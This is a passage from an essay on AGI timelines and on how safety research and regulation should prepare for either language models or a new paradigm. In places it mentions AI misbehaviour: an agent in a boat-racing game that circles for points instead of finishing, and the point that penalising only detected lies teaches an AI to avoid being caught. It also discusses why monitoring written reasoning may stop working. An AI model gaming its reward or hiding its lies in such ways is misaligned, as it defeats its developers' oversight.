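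**New software.** In the exchange over 2032, Byrnes pointed out that the tools for running large training jobs are much better than in 2018. A commenter answered that many of these tools are tuned for today's models, and that a different method would have its own bottlenecks. Byrnes agreed that only some of the tools would carry over, but thought even those would make researchers faster. Hooker describes a case that supports the commenter. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help image recognition handle rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialized chips that deep learning uses. Capsule networks are neural networks, so even a method close to current ones may not suit current software and chips.

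**Different chips.** Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. Companies that raise a billion dollars could afford that, but the extra time would roughly double a three-year scaling lag. Manufacturers also want a use that will last more than three years, so they are unlikely to start before the method has a convincing result. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could hold back text diffusion, a rival way of generating text, even if diffusion would be better in the long run.

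Sutton's approach is the most exposed to this problem. Graphics chips are fast because they process many examples together, whereas his ideal agent learns from one continuous stream and updates itself at every moment. Developers could run thousands of copies in parallel and combine what they learn, but that would be a different algorithm, which they would have to get working. If Byrnes is right that a gaming card is enough, a poor fit with the hardware matters much less, because a method that runs a hundred times too slowly on today's chips would need only about a hundred of them.

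### Ideas that never scaled

People remember the nine ideas in the table because they all succeeded. A complete table would also include ideas like capsule networks, which are nine years old and not used in any leading system, and many others that have been forgotten.

S is the time from the right idea to AGI. The right idea succeeds by definition, so a table of successes is the proper comparison. But a forecaster who measures from a particular candidate, such as JEPA or OaK, does not know that it is the right idea, so that estimate should also count failures. All four ideas in the table that date from 2014 or later reached scale within seven years. If eight equally promising ideas from the same period have not yet scaled, the chance that such an idea scales within seven years is one in three.

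The recent successes have a second bias, which affects S even for the right idea. As of December 2026, an idea first stated in 2014 or later can be in the table only if it scaled within twelve years, so slower ideas are missing. This exaggerates the drop in lag from 19–42 years for ideas stated before 2000 to 3–7 years for later ones. Some of the drop must be real, since none of the older ideas reached scale in under 19 years and four newer ones have. More researchers, more money and better hardware would all shorten the lag, but the table is not enough to estimate how large the real drop is.

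This problem affects the scaling lag less. Backpropagation and convolutional networks had to wait for graphics chips, but the other seven ideas, including three first stated in the 1990s, took two to seven years to go from a convincing result to use at scale. That is a reasonable range for the first large system built on a method that runs well on existing hardware. A method that needs new data or chips could take longer.

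### Counting from 2022 for JEPA

LeCun published his design for JEPA in 2022. Adding the median total lag of 19 years gives 2041 for its use at scale, and the middle five lags give 2028 to 2052. JEPA has already gone more than four years without reaching scale, so it can no longer match chain of thought's three-year lag. Excluding chain of thought raises the median to 21.5 years and moves the date to about 2043. These dates assume that JEPA will eventually scale. They are for a leading system that relies on it, which could be a robot controller far short of AGI.

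Counting from the convincing result gives much earlier dates. If V-JEPA 2, whose robot grasped and moved unfamiliar objects in 2025, is that result, a scaling lag of two to seven years points to 2027 to 2032. Treating it as convincing is generous, because its success rates were modest and it planned only a very short way ahead. The idea behind JEPA could also be dated to 1993, when LeCun helped build a network that compared two signatures by their embeddings. That would make the idea 33 years old, which is longer than seven of the nine total lags and equal to the lag for convolutional networks.

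The causes of past delays are a more specific guide than the dates. JEPAs can run on the same chips as language models, since V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. They are also hardly neglected, because a company with more than $1 billion is working on them. But they lack first-person video, recordings of actions and a working method for planning over long periods. Alexander's spare data centers could help with the first two only by processing recordings that someone still has to make. The planning problem requires a new idea, so the time needed to solve it counts toward W.

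## Combining the parts into one forecast

A forecaster can combine values for p, W and S into a probability of AGI by any date. The values used here illustrate how the calculation works and which inputs matter most, so the results are not an estimate of when AGI will arrive. All waits count from December 2026.

### The new-paradigm branch

Suppose the wait for the missing idea follows Lindy's law, with T years since the last comparable advance, and that scaling it up takes exactly S years. AGI then arrives within t years only if the idea arrives within the first t − S of them, so for t greater than S

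F_new(t) = (t − S) / (t − S + T)

The chance of AGI is zero for the first S years. If T = 9, the years since the transformer, and S = 5, the years from the transformer to ChatGPT, then AGI within ten years requires the idea to arrive in the first five. The chance of that is 5/14, or 36%. Within twenty years, the chance is 15/24, or 62.5%. If the idea has to be as big as deep learning, T is 16 and the figures fall to 24% and 48%. The table also includes T = 40, the years since backpropagation was convincingly demonstrated in 1986, for someone who expects AGI to need an even deeper break.

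| T | S | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 25% | 47% | 67% | 11 years |
| 9 | 5 | 0% | 36% | 62.5% | 14 years |
| 9 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 19 years |
| 16 | 2 | 16% | 33% | 53% | 18 years |
| 16 | 5 | 0% | 24% | 48% | 21 years |
| 16 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 38% | 26 years |
| 40 | 2 | 7% | 17% | 31% | 42 years |
| 40 | 5 | 0% | 11% | 27% | 45 years |
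| 40 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 50 years |

The median is always T + S, so an extra year on either input delays it by a year. For dates before the median, an extra year of S lowers the probability more than an extra year of T. With T = 9 and S = 5, an extra year of S cuts the ten-year chance from 36% to 31%, while an extra year of T cuts it only to 33%. For dates after the median, T matters more, and people also disagree about it by decades. Forecasters should therefore put the most work into estimating S for the next ten years and T for the middle of the century.

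The zeros in the table come from treating S as known. If S is equally likely to be two, five or eight years and T is 9, the chance of AGI within five years is 8% instead of zero. The ten-year and twenty-year figures hardly change, at 34% and 62%. Adding a 25% chance that the idea already exists has a much larger effect, raising the ten-year figure for T = 9 and S = 5 from 36% to 52%.

### Both branches

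The scaling branch needs its own curve. This forecast assumes that if language-model methods suffice, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within five years, 80% within ten and 90% within twenty. The curve flattens because companies cannot keep increasing their computing power and staff at today's rates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, includes such a slowdown, with chip production, investment, recruiting and energy as possible limits.

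The new-paradigm branch uses T = 9 and S = 5, with the five-year figure rounded up from 8% to 10% instead of set to zero. Weighting the two branches by 1 − p and p gives the following.

| p | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (scaling branch alone) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 69% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 58% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 47% | 69% |
| 1 (new-paradigm branch alone) | 10% | 36% | 62.5% |

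Raising p by ten points lowers the five-year chance of AGI by five points but the twenty-year chance by less than three. The median time to AGI is between five and six years when p is 0.25, about eight when it is 0.5 and about eleven when it is 0.75. Doubt about language models therefore greatly lowers the chance of AGI in the next few years, but with these inputs, even someone certain that they will fail should think AGI more likely than not within twenty years.

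### If AGI has not arrived by 2031

Suppose a forecaster starts with p at 0.5, and AGI does not arrive by the end of 2031. That outcome had a 40% chance in the scaling branch and a 90% chance in the new-paradigm branch, so by Bayes' rule

new p = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 69%

Someone who had started at 25% should move to 43%, and someone at 75% to 87%.

The median date also becomes later. In 2026 it was about 2035, eight years away, and by the end of 2031 it would be about 2040, nine years away.

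The distribution also becomes flatter. Some of the probability moves to the new-paradigm branch, where it is spread over more years. Under Lindy's law, the middle half of the distribution for the idea's arrival also widens, from 3 to 27 years ahead in 2026 to about 5 to 42 years ahead if nobody has found the idea by the end of 2031. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave another reason for the flattening in its own model, which is that computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress AGI needs covers more calendar time. The flattening depends on the long upper tail, because a bell curve gets narrower when its early years pass without AGI.

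Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, has pushed back his median forecast for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it was 2027 in February 2024, 2028 a year later and the end of 2029 by August 2025. The wait he expected grew from about three years to more than four. He named the slowdown in pretraining as one influence.

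Forecasters can update on missed milestones years before a predicted AGI date arrives, though a missed milestone is weaker evidence than a missed AGI date. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that by August 2025 AI might complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, succeeding half the time. AI missed that milestone, and progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

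Most of the evidence since then has favored the scaling branch. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem. These surprises should lower p only modestly, because Byrnes and Sutton had already made exceptions for tasks like mathematics.

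### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula treats W and S as independent, but an idea found later might scale faster because more computing power and better AI assistants would be available. Conversely, if the brain's methods are more complicated than Byrnes thinks, both the search and the scale-up would take longer. The table shows how much this dependence matters when T is 9 and S is equally likely to be two or eight years.

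| Relationship between W and S | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 13% | 33% | 62% |
| S is 2 years if W is below its median, otherwise 8 | 25% | 47% | 57% |
| S is 8 years if W is below its median, otherwise 2 | 0% | 18% | 67% |

The ten-year chance ranges from 18% to 47%, although each input has the same distribution in every row. The last two rows are extreme cases because W completely determines S. They still show that a forecaster who thinks easy ideas will also be easy to scale should give early dates much more weight than the independent calculation does.

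A curve extrapolated from language models also leaves out the possibility that a new paradigm produces AGI first, even if language models would have got there eventually. If the two routes progressed independently, the chance of AGI within ten years in the scaling branch would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.64, or 87%, instead of 80%. With p at 0.5, the overall figure would rise from 58% to 61%. The correction would be smaller if Alexander is right that the big laboratories won't pursue new paradigms while scaling works.

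Hybrids are harder to handle because a language model with continual learning added could belong to either branch. Suppose a forecaster has p at 0.5, then decides that such a system counts as a new paradigm and raises p to 0.75. If the two curves stay the same, the ten-year chance falls from 58% to 47%, even though only the label has changed. The forecaster should also have shifted the new-paradigm curve toward earlier dates, since it now includes hybrids.

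Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten, where he says a new paradigm will most likely start where language models stop and improve at the same rate. If so, extrapolating language models would give roughly the right date whether or not they reach AGI. In the formula, F_new would be the scaling curve shifted later by the length of the interruption, and p would hardly affect the forecast. This is plausible for the kind of addition Patel or Hassabis describes, but it poorly describes systems like Sutton's or Byrnes's, which would have to learn from scratch.

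### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts have an explicit branch for a new paradigm. The *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* comes closest. It assumes AGI will require fundamental theoretical advances and is meant to separate their effect from that of more computing power, so it corresponds to F_new alone.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project account for this possibility by adjusting their model's output by hand. In December 2025 one of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median date for the full automation of coding at an AI company from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model, limitations it might leave out and shortages of data. He also moved his 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but thought the two most plausible gaps were continual learning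 and learning from less data.

The August 2026 forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead combines three methods, which extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and company revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they took the close agreement between the three as mildly encouraging. The combination is a weighted average like the two-branch formula, but all three methods extrapolate the progress of today's AI, so they could agree and all be wrong if that progress stopped short. Halstead thought the result too confident and, according to the AI Futures Project, cut the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

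The group's newest forecast has much shorter timelines. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicting that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, would arrive before 2028. Both predictions are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development.

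If the new-paradigm branch has almost no chance of producing AGI within thirteen months, a 65% chance of AGI before 2028 requires p to be at most 35%, and a 35% chance requires p to be at most 65%. These limits disappear only if AI researchers can find and scale a new paradigm in that time.

The reasoning behind the new dates deserves some caution. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, but even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the AI researcher. This is the same kind of update as the one on p above. But a model in which what happened was so unlikely may be wrong, and the few simulations that survive may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked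 for the error and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's earlier median was 2032 for a less demanding milestone, a system that learns on the job as easily as a person. Patel has long regarded learning on the job as the main thing language models lack, so his change of mind is more informative about p than another early date from the AI 2027 group would be.

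Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, gives a much broader forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if misaligned, and will double the pace of science and technology. In March 2026 his median was 2038, his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years, and he put the chance of such AI arriving within five years at about one in five. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he still thought it was likely a decade away.

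Ord's forecast is close to the illustrative mixture with p at 0.75, which gives 23% within five years and a median of about eleven years. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and suggests averaging the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI as a reasonable start. He did not calculate his forecast from branches. However, averaging over experts and averaging over branches give distributions with similar shapes, because much of the disagreement between experts is about whether current methods will be enough.

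The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a later forecast than all of these, with about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A new paradigm alone does not easily explain a date that late. Even with p at 1 and S at 5, the formula gives 20% by 2039 only if T is 32, twice the time since deep learning took off. The typical panelist must expect a longer search than the recent pace of AI advances suggests, expect a much slower scale-up, or doubt that AI will soon meet the panel's demanding definition by any route.

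## Planning safety research and policy for both scenarios

Governments and research funders have to act before anyone knows whether language models will become AGI, because much of the useful preparation takes years. They can still choose sensibly by comparing what each project or policy would achieve if language models become AGI and if AGI requires a new paradigm.

### The allocation rule

The basic rule comes from the similar problem of dividing effort between an early and a late arrival of AGI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering the probability of each scenario and the impact a strategy would have in it, which it calls leverage. Forethought doesn't think work aimed at an early arrival obviously has more leverage, although people often assume it does because fewer others will have had time to help.

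Leverage depends on how crowded a line of work is and on whether it finishes in time. If each doubling of a field's funding brings about the same benefit, the value of one more dollar falls in proportion to the money already there. So for any line of work

value of an extra dollar = [(1 − p)·a₁·b₁ + p·a₂·b₂] / F

- p is the probability that AGI needs a new paradigm.
- a₁ and a₂ are the chances that the work finishes before AGI arrives, in the scaling branch and the new-paradigm branch.
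- b₁ and b₂ are the chances that the finished work turns out to be useful in each branch.
- F is the money already going to that line of work.

Suppose a foundation has $20 million for a five-year program and sets p at 0.5. In the previous section's illustrative forecast, the chance of AGI within five years was 60% in the scaling branch and 10% in the other, so the program's chance of finishing before AGI arrives is 40% in the scaling branch and 90% in the other. The other numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic, and the last column is multiplied by 1,000.

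| Line of work | Useful if language models suffice | Useful if they don't | Money already there | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of language models only | 80% | 0% | $200 million | 0.8 |
| Work that helps in both branches | 50% | 10% | $50 million | 2.9 |
| Safety of a new paradigm only | 0% | 20% | $10 million | 9.0 |

The foundation should give all $20 million to the new-paradigm line, even though that work is the least likely to be useful. As its funding grows from $10 million to $30 million, the value of an extra dollar there falls from 9 to 3, still slightly above the 2.9 for work that helps in both scenarios. A planner who controlled the whole $280 million would instead give the largest share, about 40%, to language-model safety and 23% to the new-paradigm line.

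The best allocation for the single foundation changes with the assumptions. If p is 0.2, the foundation should give about $3.5 million to the new-paradigm line and the rest to work that helps in both branches. If p stays at 0.5 but only 5% of the new-paradigm work would prove useful, that line should get less than $1 million. In all of these cases, the foundation should give nothing to language-model safety, because that field already has so much funding.

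The formula also assumes that success is equally valuable in both scenarios. If a new paradigm would be more dangerous, preparing for it deserves more weight, but only if preparation can reduce the danger.

Toby Ord similarly argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about timelines matters for what each person does, and even more for the field's combined portfolio of work. An individual researcher doesn't have to divide their effort the way the field does. Byrnes studies only the next paradigm, but in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026) he encourages anyone worried about language models to work on making them safe.

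He is less happy with the balance of the field. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), a post he reaffirmed in June 2026, he describes safety researchers who say there is at least a 50% chance that AGI will look quite different from language models, but who talk and work as if that chance were zero. His charitable explanation is that the language-model scenario is more urgent and easier to work on. These are reasons to expect a larger b₁ in the formula and to start sooner, but they don't justify leaving out the other term.

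### How much safety comes from imitation

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that language models may be easier to align than a successor modeled on the brain. Language models learn from an enormous sample of human writing, whose values mostly average out to something ordinary, so developers only have to adjust a system already fairly close to what they want. He said we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercializing language models first.

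A system that learns entirely from its own experience does not start by imitating people. Its goals depend on its reward, and rewards are easy to get wrong. An OpenAI agent trained on a boat-racing game, for example, circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The same mistake would be much more serious in a system that managed a hospital or a power grid.

Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a developer who wants to penalize an AI for lying can only do so when someone detects the lie. The AI is therefore penalized for being caught lying, which teaches it something very different. He notes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He credits Silver, Sutton and LeCun for publishing plans for this problem at all, but calls those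 plans cursory and flawed.

How much a new paradigm would lose the protection of values learned from human text depends on how far it departs from language models. If developers add continual learning to a language model, as Patel and Hassabis think possible, the system would start with those values but might not keep them as it learned. Silver wants to use no human data, which would remove this protection. LeCun's design learns from recordings of the world, but its goals come from a cost module with fixed drives, so someone would have to choose those drives well.

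The protection may also be weakening in language models, since developers now train them with more reinforcement learning. A commenter on Byrnes's reward-design post argued that pretraining gives a model a range of possible behaviors and reinforcement learning then selects among them, which would make the reward important in both scenarios. Marblestone's argument is strongest for models trained with little reinforcement learning.

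Good behavior by today's models is weak evidence about how a successor that learns differently would behave. In early 2026, an interviewer told Byrnes that he had become slightly more hopeful after using Claude Code, a programming agent that does what he asks and then stops. Byrnes replied that he expects more powerful AIs to have quite different dispositions because they will come from a different paradigm.

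### Which safety research carries over

The main lines of safety research differ in how much they need from a model trained by imitation.

| Line of research | What it needs | Value if the paradigm changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | A system that reasons in human language | Little or none |
| Interpretability (working out what a network's internal activity represents) | Access to that activity | Methods may carry over, findings mostly won't |
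| Evaluations | Tasks with measurable results | Tests of actions carry over better than written exams |
| Reward design | A system that learns from rewards | Higher than now |
| Study of human social motives | A system whose rewards resemble the brain's | High for brain-like AGI |

Reading a model's written reasoning is the safety method that depends most on imitation. A language model works through a problem in words because it learned from people who wrote that way. V-JEPA 2 plans by comparing lists of numbers, and AlphaZero by searching through moves, so neither writes anything for a monitor to read. This is a good reason to use the method now, while it works, without expecting it to work later.

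Interpretability methods should still be useful if the new paradigm is close enough to today's language models. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so tools that look for patterns in a transformer's activity can be tried on it. But a system that keeps learning also keeps changing, so a finding about it may be wrong within days. Researchers who want their work to last could test their methods on small networks that learn continually, which would also show how quickly an explanation goes out of date.

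Continual learning causes a similar problem for evaluations. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that an AI might fail to understand something during a test and work it out afterward. Evaluators test today's models for dangerous skills. With a system that learns on the job, they would also have to measure how fast it acquires them. The secure environments for running such tests would probably carry over best, since a sandbox works in much the same way whatever kind of program it contains.

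Research on human social motives would be most useful for AI safety if the paradigm that succeeds language models is brain-like. The hypothalamus and brainstem have no inborn concept of a colleague, yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes Byrnes's explanation, which is that some brain circuits learn to predict the body's innate reactions and so attach them to concepts a person has learned. If researchers understood how this makes people care about one another, developers might be able to build something similar into an AI.

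Marblestone warns against overselling this. Testing the theory would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, and even a perfect account of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence. He also accepts that if language models are enough for AGI, Byrnes's picture of the brain is of little use for AI safety.

### Preparing for a design nobody has

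Byrnes wants safety research to start early because he expects at most two years between the first impressive results and superintelligence. He doesn't think the new systems could help much with their own safety in that time. He argues that once they were good enough to do useful alignment research, they could much more easily invent superintelligence, which would need only a bit more iteration, while alignment would still need new concepts. On this view, the safety work would have to be done beforehand. Researchers who expect a brain-like system can at least study brains now.

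The opposing view is that nearer systems should get most of the effort. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Forethought's *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at early AGI to be useful if AGI comes late, but thinks work aimed at late AGI is less useful in practice if AGI comes early. The commenter had most sympathy for one exception, work on making a good future better as opposed to avoiding a disaster. Such work may have more leverage when there is more time.

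The history of the field supports both sides. Learning from human feedback began with simulated robots and games and later carried over to ChatGPT, a different kind of system. In 2017, MIRI began new research meant to put AI on a safer foundation, and in 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed. The inventors of learning from human feedback could test it on working systems, an advantage many early ideas lack.

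Early safety proposals are more likely to be useful if researchers can try them on today's small reinforcement-learning agents or world models than if they depend on guesses about an unknown design. Researchers can easily test ideas about reward design this way, but they cannot test detailed plans for supervising a system like Oak, which Sutton has not been able to build at scale.

Work on language models could also help if AGI requires a new paradigm. If language models can do research but never become AGI, a trustworthy one could do some of the safety research for its successor. Byrnes welcomes such help but expects language models to be little more than a good software tool here, as in the search for the new paradigm. Alignment research also has nothing like a proof checker to verify a model's work.

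### Rules based on computing power

Under several laws, AI systems need extra oversight if their training used more than a set amount of computation. This threshold is convenient because developers can calculate the computation before training starts, and it has been a rough guide to the ability of language models.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, images or video. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

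Whether a new paradigm would escape these rules depends on whose hardware estimate is right.

| Estimate for the first system | Operations | EU, general-purpose (10²³) | EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | California (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2×10²² | Below | Below | Below |
| One human lifetime of brain activity | 3×10²³ | Above | Below | Below |
| Greenblatt's wasteful early version | 3×10²⁶ | Above | Above | Above |

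By Byrnes's estimate, the system would be 500 times below the European threshold for systemic risk. He expects tens of thousands of people around the world to be able to train a superintelligence, so he thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where every large data center was and what it was running. By Greenblatt's estimate, the first developers would cross every threshold. The protection those thresholds provide might be temporary, because a small group could later repeat the result with a more efficient version.

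A 2025 draft treaty from MIRI's governance researchers is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²² and require countries to register clusters of more than 16 H100 chips. The ten H100s that Byrnes expects researchers to use would still fall below the registration threshold. The draft also restricts some research on algorithms, and only that part would affect a low-compute paradigm before someone trained a system with it. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results that the idea isn't worth discussing. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and a court struck down the restrictions.

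### Rules based on capability

The EU law classifies models by whether they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve. California's definition of a frontier model has no alternative to its computing threshold, although the state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

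The EU AI Act could still miss a system that needs little compute. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to reach superintelligence while its developers are still testing it, with no product and perhaps little use even inside the company. If he is right, a law that applies only once a product is on the market would come too late.

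Capability rules also need someone to run the tests. The leading companies have voluntary frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model gains a listed ability, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, but these apply only to the companies that adopt them. The frameworks have also relied on computing power to decide when to test. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, for example, aimed to test again each time a model's effective computing power, which is adjusted for better algorithms, had grown sixfold. Nobody knows how to make that adjustment for a method that learns differently.

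Regulators could combine the two triggers by keeping the computing thresholds for language models and requiring developers to report any system that matches the leading models on a list of tasks after using, say, a hundredth of their training computation. Such a result would be a strong sign of a new paradigm. The requirement would depend on self-reporting, and a system that was slow to learn language might trigger it only at the end of Byrnes's two years. It would still be better than relying on computing thresholds alone, which such a system would never reach.

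Some measures don't depend on a threshold. Byrnes suggests that governments could announce that companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and he is open to changes in liability. He thinks each would help slightly. He also describes how a single group with excellent secrecy and a long lead could deliberately slow the last stage by using up that lead on careful testing. He thinks this could gain months, not years.

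### Pauses and campaigns against language models

Byrnes argues in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that a pause on training very large models would probably be good if AGI will be a language model and probably counterproductive if it will be something very different. He reasons that companies can improve AI either by scaling up or by finding better algorithms, so blocking scaling would lead them to put more effort into algorithms, which the new paradigm depends on.

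Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, expects the laboratories to try new paradigms only when scaling stops working. A legal limit on scaling could have the same effect as a technical one. But there is evidence that some algorithms work best at large scale, and a limit on big training runs would make such algorithms harder to recognize.

The decision can be put as a simple inequality. If a pause would bring a benefit B in the scaling branch and do harm H in the new-paradigm branch, it is worth having when

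(1 − p)·B > p·H, or p < B / (B + H)

If the benefit and harm of a pause are equal, pausing makes sense only when the chance that a big idea is missing is below 50%, which is about where Hassabis puts it. If the harm is half the benefit, the limit rises to 67%.

Byrnes also worries that public campaigns could lead to public support for the research he considers most dangerous, which aims to replace language models. Most campaigns criticize language models, and researchers trying to replace these models can easily agree. He says that almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "adaptability". He believes they are sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade regulators as they have persuaded themselves.

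He admits that the alternative message has a poor record, and imagines campaigners telling him that hardly anyone paid attention until they could point to a chatbot. Warnings about future AI that specify no particular technology go back to Alan Turing. A campaign could reduce the problem by asking for limits on what AI systems may do, whatever their design. Exempting the builders of alternatives would then be no easier than exempting the builders of language models.

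Byrnes would rather slow the spread of ideas. He asks researchers not to publish insights that bring powerful AI closer, and asks managers not to base pay and promotion on open publications. He points to SpaceX as a company that publishes far less than AI companies do. He doesn't expect this to gain much time. Publishing less would also make new paradigms harder for outsiders to see coming, which is a drawback if there will be little warning anyway.

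### Whether the date matters

Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away makes little difference to what we should do. People routinely plan 25 years ahead for retirement, infrastructure and climate change, so he would want urgent work now in either case.

He is right about whether to start, but the choice of what to start depends heavily on the date. A brain-mapping project that needs ten years would be worthless for safety if a brain-like AGI arrives in five years, but would finish in time if it arrives in 25. If the probability is spread evenly over Byrnes's range, as before, the project has about a 70% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. A funder who knew the date was far off could also invest its money and have more to spend later. At 5% a year after inflation, the foundation's $20 million would grow to about $53 million in twenty years. The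 foundation should pay people who already know the field if it has only five years, but it could train new people if it has 25.

Byrnes's claim fits his own situation better than a funder's. He has one main research program and would pursue it on either date.

### Whether any plan is defensible

By contrast, the Effective Altruism Forum user who argued with Byrnes over 2032 asked whether any course of action makes sense if we can't assign probabilities to very different futures. In one of the user's examples, AGI combines deep learning with symbolic AI and takes off suddenly. In another, scientists emulate a human brain around 2125, and the result improves gradually over the next forty years. A plan would have to be good in both, and its supporters would have to show that it wouldn't backfire.

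A safety portfolio can include work that is useful in only one scenario. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says it is a mistake to choose the plan that minimizes regret over the one that does the most good, or to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Suppose the sudden scenario has a 5% chance, and a $100 million program would cut the risk of human extinction in it by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the program would save 40,000 lives on average, at $2,500 each. American regulators accept costs of more than $10 million per life saved. The program would still be worth funding if the scenario were a thousand times less likely, since it would then cost $2.5 million per life.

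The second requirement, that the program reduces the risk, is harder to meet because some safety work could increase it. Byrnes keeps some of his ideas about the limits of language models private in case they help someone build the successor. His research on social motives seems less risky, because he thinks the main obstacle to brain-like AGI is the learning algorithm and not the rewards.

Someone who can't estimate p can't tell whether a pause on large training runs would help or harm. This uncertainty matters much less for secure testing environments, research on rewards, or legal permission to cooperate on safety, because a different value of p would change how much they are worth but is unlikely to make them harmful.
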